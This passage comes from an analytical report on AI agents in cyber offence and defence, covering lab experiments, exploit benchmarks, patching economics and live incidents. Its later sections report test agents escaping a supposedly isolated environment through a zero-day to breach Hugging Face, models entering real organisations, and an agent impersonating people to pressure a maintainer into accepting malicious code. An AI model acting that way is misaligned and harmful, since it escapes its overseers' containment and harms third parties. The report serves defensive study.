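In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) reused the same two networks and attacking model. They mainly wanted to test whether an agent can imitate a known state hacking group well enough to mislead investigators, so they gave the attacker five different identities. They ran each identity against each of two defending models on each network, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours, and again gave the defender a 30-minute head start. They counted all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as defended or stalemates.

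Two runs make the split a little less clear. Under the study's rule, a run counts as a compromise only if the attacker takes three machines or gains control of the directory. But the study counted one enterprise run as a compromise although the attacker took only the two firewalls. It counted one military run as defended although the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended. Reclassifying both runs would make the split nine to one on each network, which is still a very large difference.

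Detection speed did not explain who won. The fastest detection in the study came 8 minutes into an attack on an enterprise network, and the attacker still took all 12 machines. In another enterprise run, the defender never noticed the attacker, which controlled the whole directory within 84 minutes. On the military network, one defender missed more than 80,000 login attempts and still lost nothing.

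Hardening done before the attack explains more of the difference between the defenders. Opus and alias2-mini defended the same enterprise network against the same five identities, and the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines against Opus and 9.8 against alias2-mini. Balassone and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to alias2-mini's failure to replace default passwords. In the two runs where Opus changed the directory's passwords early and this blocked the attacker's progress, the attacker took only two and three machines. Opus may well have been better at other things too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the passwords. An easy way to isolate it would have been to give alias2-mini a list of passwords to change and run it again.

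Some of the defenders' hardening backfired. One Opus defender left a readable password in a temporary folder, and the attacker found it. Another caused five incidents by making overly aggressive changes. An alias2-mini defender locked itself out.

### Why one network fell and the other held

Balassone and colleagues give most of the credit to segmentation. They describe the enterprise network as flat and the military one as divided by gateways that stopped the attacker at the edge. But they also report seven segments in the enterprise network and only six in the military one. If segmentation made the difference, it was because the military firewalls refused more connections. This fits the attack-graph calculations for the invented firm, where the benefit came from the connections the firewall removed.

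The two networks differ in other ways that would produce the same split:

- **Passwords.** The enterprise network had factory passwords on its equipment and reused passwords across services. The military network's outward-facing machines had strong ones.
- **Separate authority.** The hospital group and the government agency each have their own directory, so an attacker has to win twice.
- **Time.** Without any defender, the enterprise network fell in about four hours and the military one in about 48. The 20-run study gave the attacker five and a half.

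Of these, the time limit casts the most doubt on the claim that segmentation held. An attacker facing no defender would probably not have taken the military network in five and a half hours either. In the earlier experiment, the attacker's first session there without a defender lasted 4 hours 10 minutes and took only three machines. Balassone and colleagues reply that longer sessions would have changed nothing, since the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating themselves. But the attacker without a defender also had sessions that stalled, and it eventually took the network after several fresh starts. The military result is therefore good evidence that the attackers were delayed for a long time, but weak evidence that they could never have taken the network.

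Outcomes were repeatable across ten runs on each network, but the experiment covered only two networks. Separating the effect of segmentation from that of passwords would require putting the military network's firewall rules on the enterprise network without changing the passwords, then doing the reverse.

Two features of the attacker also limit how well these results apply to current agents. Although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told it to be stealthy, it made so much noise that they think their tests overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. It also ran on a model from February 2026 that completed, on average, only half the steps of The Last Ones. Neither study tested anything like the Astra models. A stronger model would also help the defender, but the alias2-mini results suggest that a defender who only has to carry out known hardening steps gains less from a better model than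 an attacker does.

### When the service has to stay up

Unlike the other two, the third experiment measured whether defending a machine disrupted its services. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training site. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The site checked throughout whether each machine's services were working and took points off if they were not.

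| Result, out of 46 teams | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained first access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks easier than attack in the first two rows, and the difference is statistically significant, but it disappears once the service has to stay up. Fourteen of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw lost some availability, often because the defending agent changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Eleven matches produced a winner and twelve were draws. In ten of the eleven, the teams had equal attack scores and uptime decided the result.

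The result does not show that attack and defence are equally hard. Fixing one flaw is a low bar for a defender, because an attacker may use another. The strictest measure, however, is harsh on defenders. Attackers broke into 13 of the 46 machines, but only 7 of the 33 that survived count as complete defences. Most of the others survived because the attacker ran out of time or skill. With only 46 teams, the gap between the 28.3% break-in rate and the 15.2% complete-defence rate is consistent with anything from a small defender's advantage to an attacker's lead of 30 percentage points. The agents also had some human help, and Sonnet 4 is now several generations old.

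The drop from 25 to 11 is the useful finding. These agents could find a fix in minutes, but in more than half of cases they couldn't apply it without breaking something, even on a single machine that nothing else depended on.

### Whether a live organisation can let agents defend it

Chismon's September post, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), builds a general argument around this problem. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, and success is easy to recognise because the exploit either works or doesn't. Automated systems do well with that kind of signal, but defence often has no clear moment of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's mistake can disrupt the systems it is trying to protect. Chismon's examples, as Martin reports them, are a patch that takes down the company's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks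 a business function. Somebody has to weigh each such action and take responsibility for it, so defenders cannot hand the work to agents as freely as attackers can.

The experiments support Chismon's point about the risk. Their defenders cut off servers, locked themselves out and exposed passwords, though in a laboratory this disrupted no business. An AI defender is also a valuable target. While developing their tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran both agents from one shared computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords.

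The best reply is that all this is true but doesn't matter very much. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, made this case in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a few weeks before Chismon's post. He points out that self-spreading attacks are decades old, and that established defences that need no AI stop even the fastest of them. On this view, a defender who has hardened the network properly has less need to outpace the attacker. The 20 runs offer limited support for this, since early password changes and firewall rules mattered more than detection. Chismon similarly advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way while agentic defence matures.

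The Astra models took over the Zero Energy network even though it was largely hardened, so hardening alone is not enough against attackers like these. A person or an automated system also has to respond to attacks, at weekends as well as in office hours.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes authorizing security agents separately for each kind of action, with a person accountable for it and a date when the permission expires. This meets Chismon's demand for accountability without requiring a person to approve every step. Chismon's post offers compatible criteria for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

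The harm from a defensive agent's mistakes depends heavily on which machines it may isolate. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent wrongly isolates one machine a day. If it may isolate only laptops, and one employee loses half an hour each time, the firm loses about 180 hours of work a year, which is far cheaper than employing night staff. If one mistake in a hundred instead hits the central login service and stops a thousand people working for half an hour, those three or four errors a year lose the firm about 1,800 hours. The firm can avoid most of this damage by not letting the agent isolate the login service. But then an intruder who reaches that service can keep working until a person responds, and delay is most dangerous there.

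The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, imagines them doing so without necessarily needing human intervention. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the project needs AI that organisations can use confidently on live systems at scale. Chismon considers it an unsolved problem to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough for that, and suggests starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

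## Patching against agents that find new flaws

Zero Energy could not show how much up-to-date software helps, because its machines had gone at least ten weeks without a patch. How much patching helps against an agent depends on how quickly the agent can turn a published flaw into an attack and how often it can succeed without one. OpenAI and outside testers measured both in 2026.

### Attacks built from published flaws

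Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 flaws, all since fixed, in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, the researchers score an agent by how far it gets with each flaw, from reaching the faulty code, to crashing the program, to running any code it chooses. They leave the software's standard protections on.

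The agent receives a short description of each flaw and a copy of the fix. An attacker has much the same information on the day a supplier releases an update, since the update shows what was wrong with the old version. A high score is therefore a worrying sign for organisations that haven't installed the fix, but it is weak evidence about the risk to those that have.

GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code on only a few of the flaws, according to Bugcrowd, a security company involved in the research. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the successor model, reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

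In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, OpenAI doubts the perfect score because Astra may have seen these old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different old one and succeeded with that. An agent can do the same to a company that has fixed a widely reported flaw but missed an older one.

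To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Different scoring may explain some of Astra's drop from 100%. The original test gives partial credit and pools five attempts at each flaw, whereas OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of full success. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because an agent may never solve the hardest flaws. The scores alone don't show how much Astra relied on memory.

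During the newer test, Astra also found and used two zero-days in the same software. Patching the 20 listed flaws would not have fixed these two.

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers a wider range of software, including ordinary programs and the Linux kernel. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must produce a working attack. In May, *ExploitGym* reported 157 successes for Claude Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, and the models still had some success with widely used defences switched on. On a revised set of 869 tasks, OpenAI reports success rates of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol. These results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the task set and test conditions changed.

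Taken together with the tests on newer flaws, the results fall into two groups:

| Test | What the agent attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Would full patching have closed the flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 published flaws | 78.5% | 100% | Yes |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | 20 recent published flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | Yes, apart from two zero-days |
| ExploitGym | 869 published flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | Yes |
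| Sandbox Bench | 22 programs, all but one with zero-days | 4.5% | 45.5% | Almost never |
| FrontierCyber | 226 tasks on current products | 15% | 38% | Only where the agent used a published flaw |

### New flaws in up-to-date software

The last two rows matter most to an organisation that already patches promptly. OpenAI built Sandbox Bench from programs similar to those it uses to contain untrusted code and files. Astra broke 10 of the 22 programs and Sol broke one. Astra's 10 included one of three programs that control outgoing network traffic. Wang and colleagues argued that an attacker can undo segmentation with a zero-day in a firewall, and this result suggests that agents can sometimes find such flaws. Three targets are too few to estimate the success rate reliably. OpenAI's own systems have further layers of protection behind each of these programs.

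In its FrontierCyber tests, Irregular gives an agent a security goal, such as accessing restricted data, to pursue against real, current products with no planted flaws. The agent may succeed by finding a zero-day or by using a published flaw in a realistic set-up, so a success does not always show that the agent could beat a fully patched product. Irregular groups the tasks by expected difficulty.

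| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. People are evidently poor at predicting which products an agent will find difficult, so a company can't safely assume that its toughest-looking product will take an agent the longest to break into. Neither model solved any of the seven elite tasks, but seven is a small sample. If Astra could solve a third of such tasks, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

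The zero-days that Astra found on FrontierCyber differ greatly in what they are worth to an attacker:

- **A widely used database.** Astra took control of the database program, and the flaw was present even in the latest release. A company that had installed every available update was still open to attack. But the attacker needed a network connection to the database, so a firewall that allowed only a few machines to connect would have kept most intruders away.
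- **A browser.** Astra ran code inside the browser, but Irregular had switched off the protection that separates web content from the rest of the computer. Under normal settings an attacker would have needed another flaw to get any further.
- **A mobile phone.** An app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. This could do harm, but it would hardly help an intruder cross a company network.

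In most of these tests, Astra had the source code, which companies that sell closed software don't publish. Keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to. In SRE-Bench, agents must work out how 262 finished programs behave without seeing their source code. The underlying software was written privately, so no model could have seen it in training. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

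In the hardest test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product, internet access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. In one run, the product was a web browser, and Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack that got out of the browser and onto the computer itself. The experts then discovered that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

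Those 12 hours are the best estimate these tests give of how much time the missing protections add. The estimate is rough, because Astra began the second stage with everything it had learned in the first. An agent that started on the official release might have needed more or less than 41 hours in total.

The other run targeted a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours Astra had found several unknown flaws and used one of them to give an ordinary account full control. According to OpenAI, the browser attack works when the browser opens a web file, so it could give an attacker a foothold. The operating system attack requires an account on the machine, so it helps an intruder gain privileges after getting in. Neither attack alone would let an intruder move across a network.

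These successes contrast with Irregular's finding that Astra could not break fully hardened targets. The loose meaning of "hardened" explains part of the gap, and effort probably explains some of it too, since Irregular tested Astra without internet access. Irregular's own browser success also came with a major protection off. OpenAI describes one success on each product and gives no failure rate, so an attacker with the same model could not count on repeating either.

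Full patching protects less against an agent like this, but only attackers who can run one benefit. At launch, the public version refused even to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw. For now, patching still blocks the many attackers who depend on published flaws, though fewer will depend on them as open-weight models catch up.

### The race after disclosure

Before the recent surge, attackers used only a tiny share of published flaws. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* gives the NCSC's figures for 2025. The public record gained more than 40,000 entries that year, while the American cybersecurity agency CISA added about 400 flaws to its list of those attackers are known to have used. Around 40 of the 400 were zero-days when attackers first used them.

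On those numbers, fixes could in principle have beaten the attackers to nine out of ten flaws on the list, though often by a short margin. BISS Ltd's *Attackers move fast. Are you patching fast enough?* cites VulnCheck, a firm that tracks the use of flaws in attacks, which counted 159 newly exploited flaws in the first three months of 2025. Almost 30% of them were under attack within 24 hours of disclosure. BISS is a small IT supplier with services to sell, but the pattern agrees with the NCSC's view that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had already fallen to days and could fall to hours, as City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reported.

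Qualys put the average time to exploit at minus seven days, which can be consistent with CISA's one zero-day in ten because a single very early attack can pull an average below zero. If attackers use one flaw 100 days before its disclosure and nine others three days after, the average is about minus seven days, yet prompt patching would help with nine of the ten. An organisation deciding how fast to patch needs to know how many attacks begin on each day after disclosure, which an average doesn't show.

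The number of recorded security flaws jumped in 2026, passing 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's French news report *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

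At a steady 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, about twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that British officials say they have seen no matching rise in exploitation so far. Both statements can be true if officials are counting attacks while VulnCheck counts flaws that somebody has used at least once. Attackers may also take months to start using a newly published flaw, in which case the 2026 figures are still incomplete.

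Organisations often patch flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them. According to Martin, the NCSC's annual review found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that had patches available, because the victims had not installed them in time. Ordinary patching would have helped these victims a lot, whatever agents can do with zero-days.

### Fourteen days or a few hours

Cyber Essentials allows 14 days for serious fixes, but in December the NCSC asked for internet-facing systems to be fixed within hours. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of unfixed flaws equals the rate at which new flaws arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays open. If a firm's internet-facing products need ten serious fixes a month, it would have about five unfixed flaws on average if each fix took 14 days, and fewer than one if each took hours.

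| Serious fixes a month | Time to install | Average number of open flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 days | 4.7 |
| 20 | 14 days | 9.3 |
| 20 | 7 days | 4.7 |
| 20 | 12 hours | 0.3 |

If the number of new flaws doubled and a firm kept the same patching deadline, it would have twice as many unpatched flaws at any moment. To keep that number from rising, it would have to install fixes in half the time. This is a better argument for shortening the deadline than the speed of any single attack, because it applies even if attackers get no faster.

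Patching work grows more slowly than the number of flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, notes that big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, so administrators may not have to install more updates than before. But an update that changes more code takes longer to test. Greater Birmingham Chambers (2026) predicted in May that some firms seeking Cyber Essentials certification would find that their patching process could not handle the volume.

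The main reason to delay an update is to test it, since a faulty one can take down the service it was meant to protect. Suppose one update in a hundred breaks a server and costs £5,000 to fix, two weeks of testing would always catch the fault, and a break-in costs £500,000. Installing at once then costs £50 per update on average, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in through the flaw during those two weeks is above one in 10,000. The chance could easily be higher than that for a public web server once an attack is circulating. It is probably much lower for a printer on an internal network, at least until an intruder is inside.

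This supports the NCSC's decision to ask for speed only at the edge of the network. Computer Weekly reports that the agency's earlier guidance follows a similar order, starting with the perimeter, then cloud systems, then on-premises systems. According to The Record, the NCSC wants updates to install automatically where possible, which removes the delay of waiting for someone to install them.

*AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), from the law firm Clyde & Co, gives three reasons why fast patching is not enough: a patch may not exist yet, testing takes time, and a stopgap such as switching off a service is often a business decision as much as a technical one. The firm recommends segmentation, monitoring and other controls for systems that have to wait for a patch. It also advises companies to rehearse their emergency procedures, which is sensible because a change that needs several managers'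 approval is unlikely to happen within hours on a weekend.

Exposing fewer services to the internet avoids some of these problems, because a service that outsiders can't reach needs no emergency patch. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC's December advice is to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it before patching what is left. The NCSC also suggests moving many services behind a login system or a VPN, a gateway that admits only approved users. That leaves fewer products to patch in a hurry but concentrates the risk in the gateway, which becomes the product that most needs a fix within hours. Devices at the network's edge were among the most frequent targets in the 2025 figures that BISS Ltd quotes.

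### Whether fixing can catch up with finding

Defenders may still prevail in the long run. The NCSC argues in its annual review that they will keep a structural advantage because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. It adds that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and discipline. Suppliers and public bodies can also run the kind of agent an attacker would use before the attacker does. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, British officials used leading AI models to look for weaknesses in live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes two further uses, investigating suspicious activity and automating the response.

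Fixing flaws should slow an agent that searches for new ones. If the agent searches a product at random, and all the flaws it can find are equally easy to find, the average time to the first one is inversely proportional to the number left. If the search takes ten hours on average today, fixing half of those flaws would raise the average to twenty.

| Share of findable flaws fixed | Average time to find one |
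|---|---|
| None | 10 hours |
| 50% | 20 hours |
| 90% | 100 hours |
| 99% | 1,000 hours, or about six weeks |

The benefit comes late, as it did in McQueen's formula, where fixing the last known flaw added most of the delay. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which favours defenders because both sides tend to find the same easy ones first. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of findable flaws, but a better AI model can find flaws that the last one missed, and suppliers keep adding code with new mistakes.

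Patching has been slow so far. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software and reports them to the maintainers. In a critical review of the project's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If the same share of a product's findable flaws were fixed, the average search in the table would grow from 10 hours to less than 10 and a half.

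The count is a snapshot, and some of the unfixed flaws may be recent reports, so the final share of fixed flaws should be higher. Even so, it shows that work piles up after a flaw is found. Finding a flaw now takes little effort, but a maintainer, often a volunteer on an open-source project, still has to confirm the report, approve a fix and check that it breaks nothing. Until then, customers have no patch to install, and an attacker's agent may find the same flaw.

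AI can also do some of this work. After its browser and operating system tests, OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and passed the findings to the maintainers. But this shortens only one of the three delays, because somebody still has to accept responsibility for the patch and customers still have to install it.

There is a third view, set out in a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. On this view, if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment and the use of insiders. Software flaws would then matter less to who wins in the long run. That may be right eventually, but it doesn't help an organisation in the years before then, when one side may be using the tools much more widely than the other.

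Defenders have a head start because developers have so far let approved ones use their strongest cyber models before the general public, and AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months. If a supplier finds a flaw and delivers a fix in that time, the flaw is useless to an attacker who has to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. At the patching rate in Anthropic's ledger, suppliers would not fix most of the flaws before attackers could search for them too. An advantage for defenders therefore looks plausible for products with large, well-paid maintenance teams and automatic updates, such as the main browsers, but much less plausible for small open-source projects.

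Patching doesn't protect products whose makers have stopped supporting them, because agents can keep finding flaws that nobody will fix. In NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Whitehouse blames such backlogs of unfixed flaws on organisations that put short-term gains ahead of building resilient products. The agency's December advice is to replace or remove any internet-facing system that its owners cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside it.

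## Tests and attacks on live networks

Live networks include forgotten machines, outside suppliers, and users who sometimes notice an intruder, all of which Zero Energy left out. Researchers also cannot reset a real company's network and attack it twelve times. The evidence therefore consists of a few authorised tests, mostly on one organisation each, and intrusions that someone discovered and chose to make public.

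### A university network with 8,000 machines

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of AI agents and human testers. The Stanford-led team had ten professional testers and several AI agents test a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions, so the test assumed that an attacker already had limited access.

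The university's rules resembled Cyber Essentials. They required strict patching, monthly scans for known flaws with deadlines based on severity, and a firewall on each machine. Systems with a higher risk rating also needed malware protection and software to detect intruders. Each of the ten professionals still found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system, and together they found 49 distinct flaws. They got in through weaknesses that such rules forbid, including outdated server software and default or weak passwords. On a network of this size, a rule that administrators follow on 99% of machines leaves 80 exceptions.

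The best agent was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built themselves and ran in two versions with different models.

| Tester | Valid findings in about 10 hours | Share of reports that were valid | Approximate cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 3 to 13 each, 6.9 on average | 75% to 100% | $290 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 82% | $66 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | $30 |

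The last column gives the cost per valid finding, based on the professionals' flat fee of $2,000 or ten hours of the agent's average running cost. It excludes the cost of the researchers who watched the agents throughout and of the staff time spent on false reports. On a score that combined difficulty and severity, the first version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional. The other agents did much worse. Two refused the task, one stalled while exploring, and the rest finished in under two hours with mostly superficial findings.

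An agent can get past accidental protection that stops people. One old server's web page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to load it. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. However, 80% of the professionals took over a Windows machine that people could control through a graphical interface, and neither version of ARTEMIS did. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about the flaw in that machine and three others it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could carry out the attacks but had not recognised the opportunities, a weakness that better models than the 2025 ones in this test may not share.

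The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows how many openings remain in a network with sensible patching rules, but not how long an intruder would have lasted. The sample was also too small for statistical tests of the differences between people and agents.

### British and American governments test their own systems

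AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a full copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The agents began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data.

One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data on AISI's platform, for less than £150 in model usage. The route existed because of a mistake in how AISI had set up the isolation between users, so no supplier's patch would have closed it. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. As with the router error on Zero Energy, the design included a separation that the running system lacked.

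AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system correctly identified some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to use other accounts. An organisation with a commercial alerting system may therefore still get no alert during an attack. AISI did not test whether anyone could have stopped the agent in time.

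The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a wider, month-long exercise in which teams used AI to search the published source code of nine government organisations. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. Some would have let an outsider bypass a login or run code on a government system. The departments have fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The count overstates what an intruder could have used, because the teams reviewed code and did not attack running networks. Other security controls already covered some of the weaknesses.

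Even networks with far stricter protection contain flaws. In an Associated Press interview carried by KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed American official said Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies. The Next Web (2026) cautions that this is a test result and not a breach. The result does not show that an outsider could have reached the flaws.

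### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

A private test of Anthropic's systems became a public dispute in October 2026, when the security start-up Cathedral said its agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral worked under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT administration. Cathedral says they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages.

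Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems, but said it never reached customers' conversations, source code or the parameters of Anthropic's models. The company also said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the suppliers' products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

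The two accounts of how long the attack took may both be right. If the agents failed for three days (an invented figure) and then needed 12 hours on another route, the whole attack took 84 hours. Cathedral's figure covers only the route that worked, but a defender planning its response needs the total. If Anthropic's version is correct, its own software held up well and its level of protection depended on its suppliers' software. A customer can do little about flaws in a supplier's product except install fixes, restrict who can connect to it and limit what it can reach.

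That last measure may have kept the agents away from the source code and model parameters, but outsiders can't tell. Cathedral says it held back deliberately, so the agents may have stopped before they met a barrier. A criminal would not have held back, and even a same-day response might have come too late, since copying salary records takes minutes.

### The campaign that ran through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used its Claude model against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and other fields. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported 'AI-orchestrated cyber espionage' campaign using Claude* (2025) reports that the model explored the targets, developed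 the attacks and copied out the data with little human involvement.

People still did some of the work in this campaign. TheBlaze quotes Anthropic's estimate that the agents carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People had to check the results because the agents sometimes presented publicly available information as a discovery. The campaign falls slightly short of the definition of autonomy used for the tests on cyber ranges.

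Anthropic said the attackers succeeded against a small number of the 30 targets. This is one of the few real campaigns with a known number of targets, but the company did not name them, so outsiders cannot compare the defences of the organisations that were breached with those of the others. The attackers were exposed because they relied on a commercial model whose developer could see how they used it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers avoids that risk.

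### Test agents that attacked real organisations

Several of the best-documented intrusions of 2026 happened during developers' tests of their models' hacking skills, when the agents reached real systems.

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried out the entire attack and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after the disclosure.

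OpenAI had tried to contain the agents with an extreme form of segmentation, a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. According to Fortune (2026), the agents got out through a zero-day in another company's product, a flaw that had no patch at the time but that the supplier has since fixed. Wang and colleagues built this weakness into their metric, in which the software that enforces a boundary can itself contain a flaw.

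Hugging Face ended the attack by detecting it, and says it did the detection and analysis largely with its own AI. This live case is better evidence for AI-assisted defence than any of the laboratory experiments. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials OpenAI's agents had used when OpenAI asked it to do so.

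**Three organisations that Claude models entered.** After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models got in without a zero-day, through weak passwords and exposed services, according to the newsletter The Deep View. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the organisations had not noticed, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

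Later in July, AISI's staff were comparing two cyber ranges with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and posed as several people to press a volunteer maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

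The agent tried to get a person to let it through, and the rule that a human must approve each change stopped it. Patching and segmentation played no part. AISI says that in several cases the agent was stopped only narrowly, and by people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's own monitoring didn't flag the unusual outgoing traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

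Google and Meta models also reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin reports that in most of the cases from all four developers, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These agents were among the most capable in the world, but most of the intrusions did not require that level of capability.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

From September onwards, criminals and states were using agents too. They run what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", software that came from authorised security testers. Martin explains that attackers combine it with open-weight models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents.

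Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the frameworks attacked their targets' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold from which an agent or a person could continue. These footholds may matter more than they seem to, because the assumed-compromise tests start from one.

The most prominent victim was the European Commission, where an October intrusion reportedly involved one of these frameworks. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the same software.

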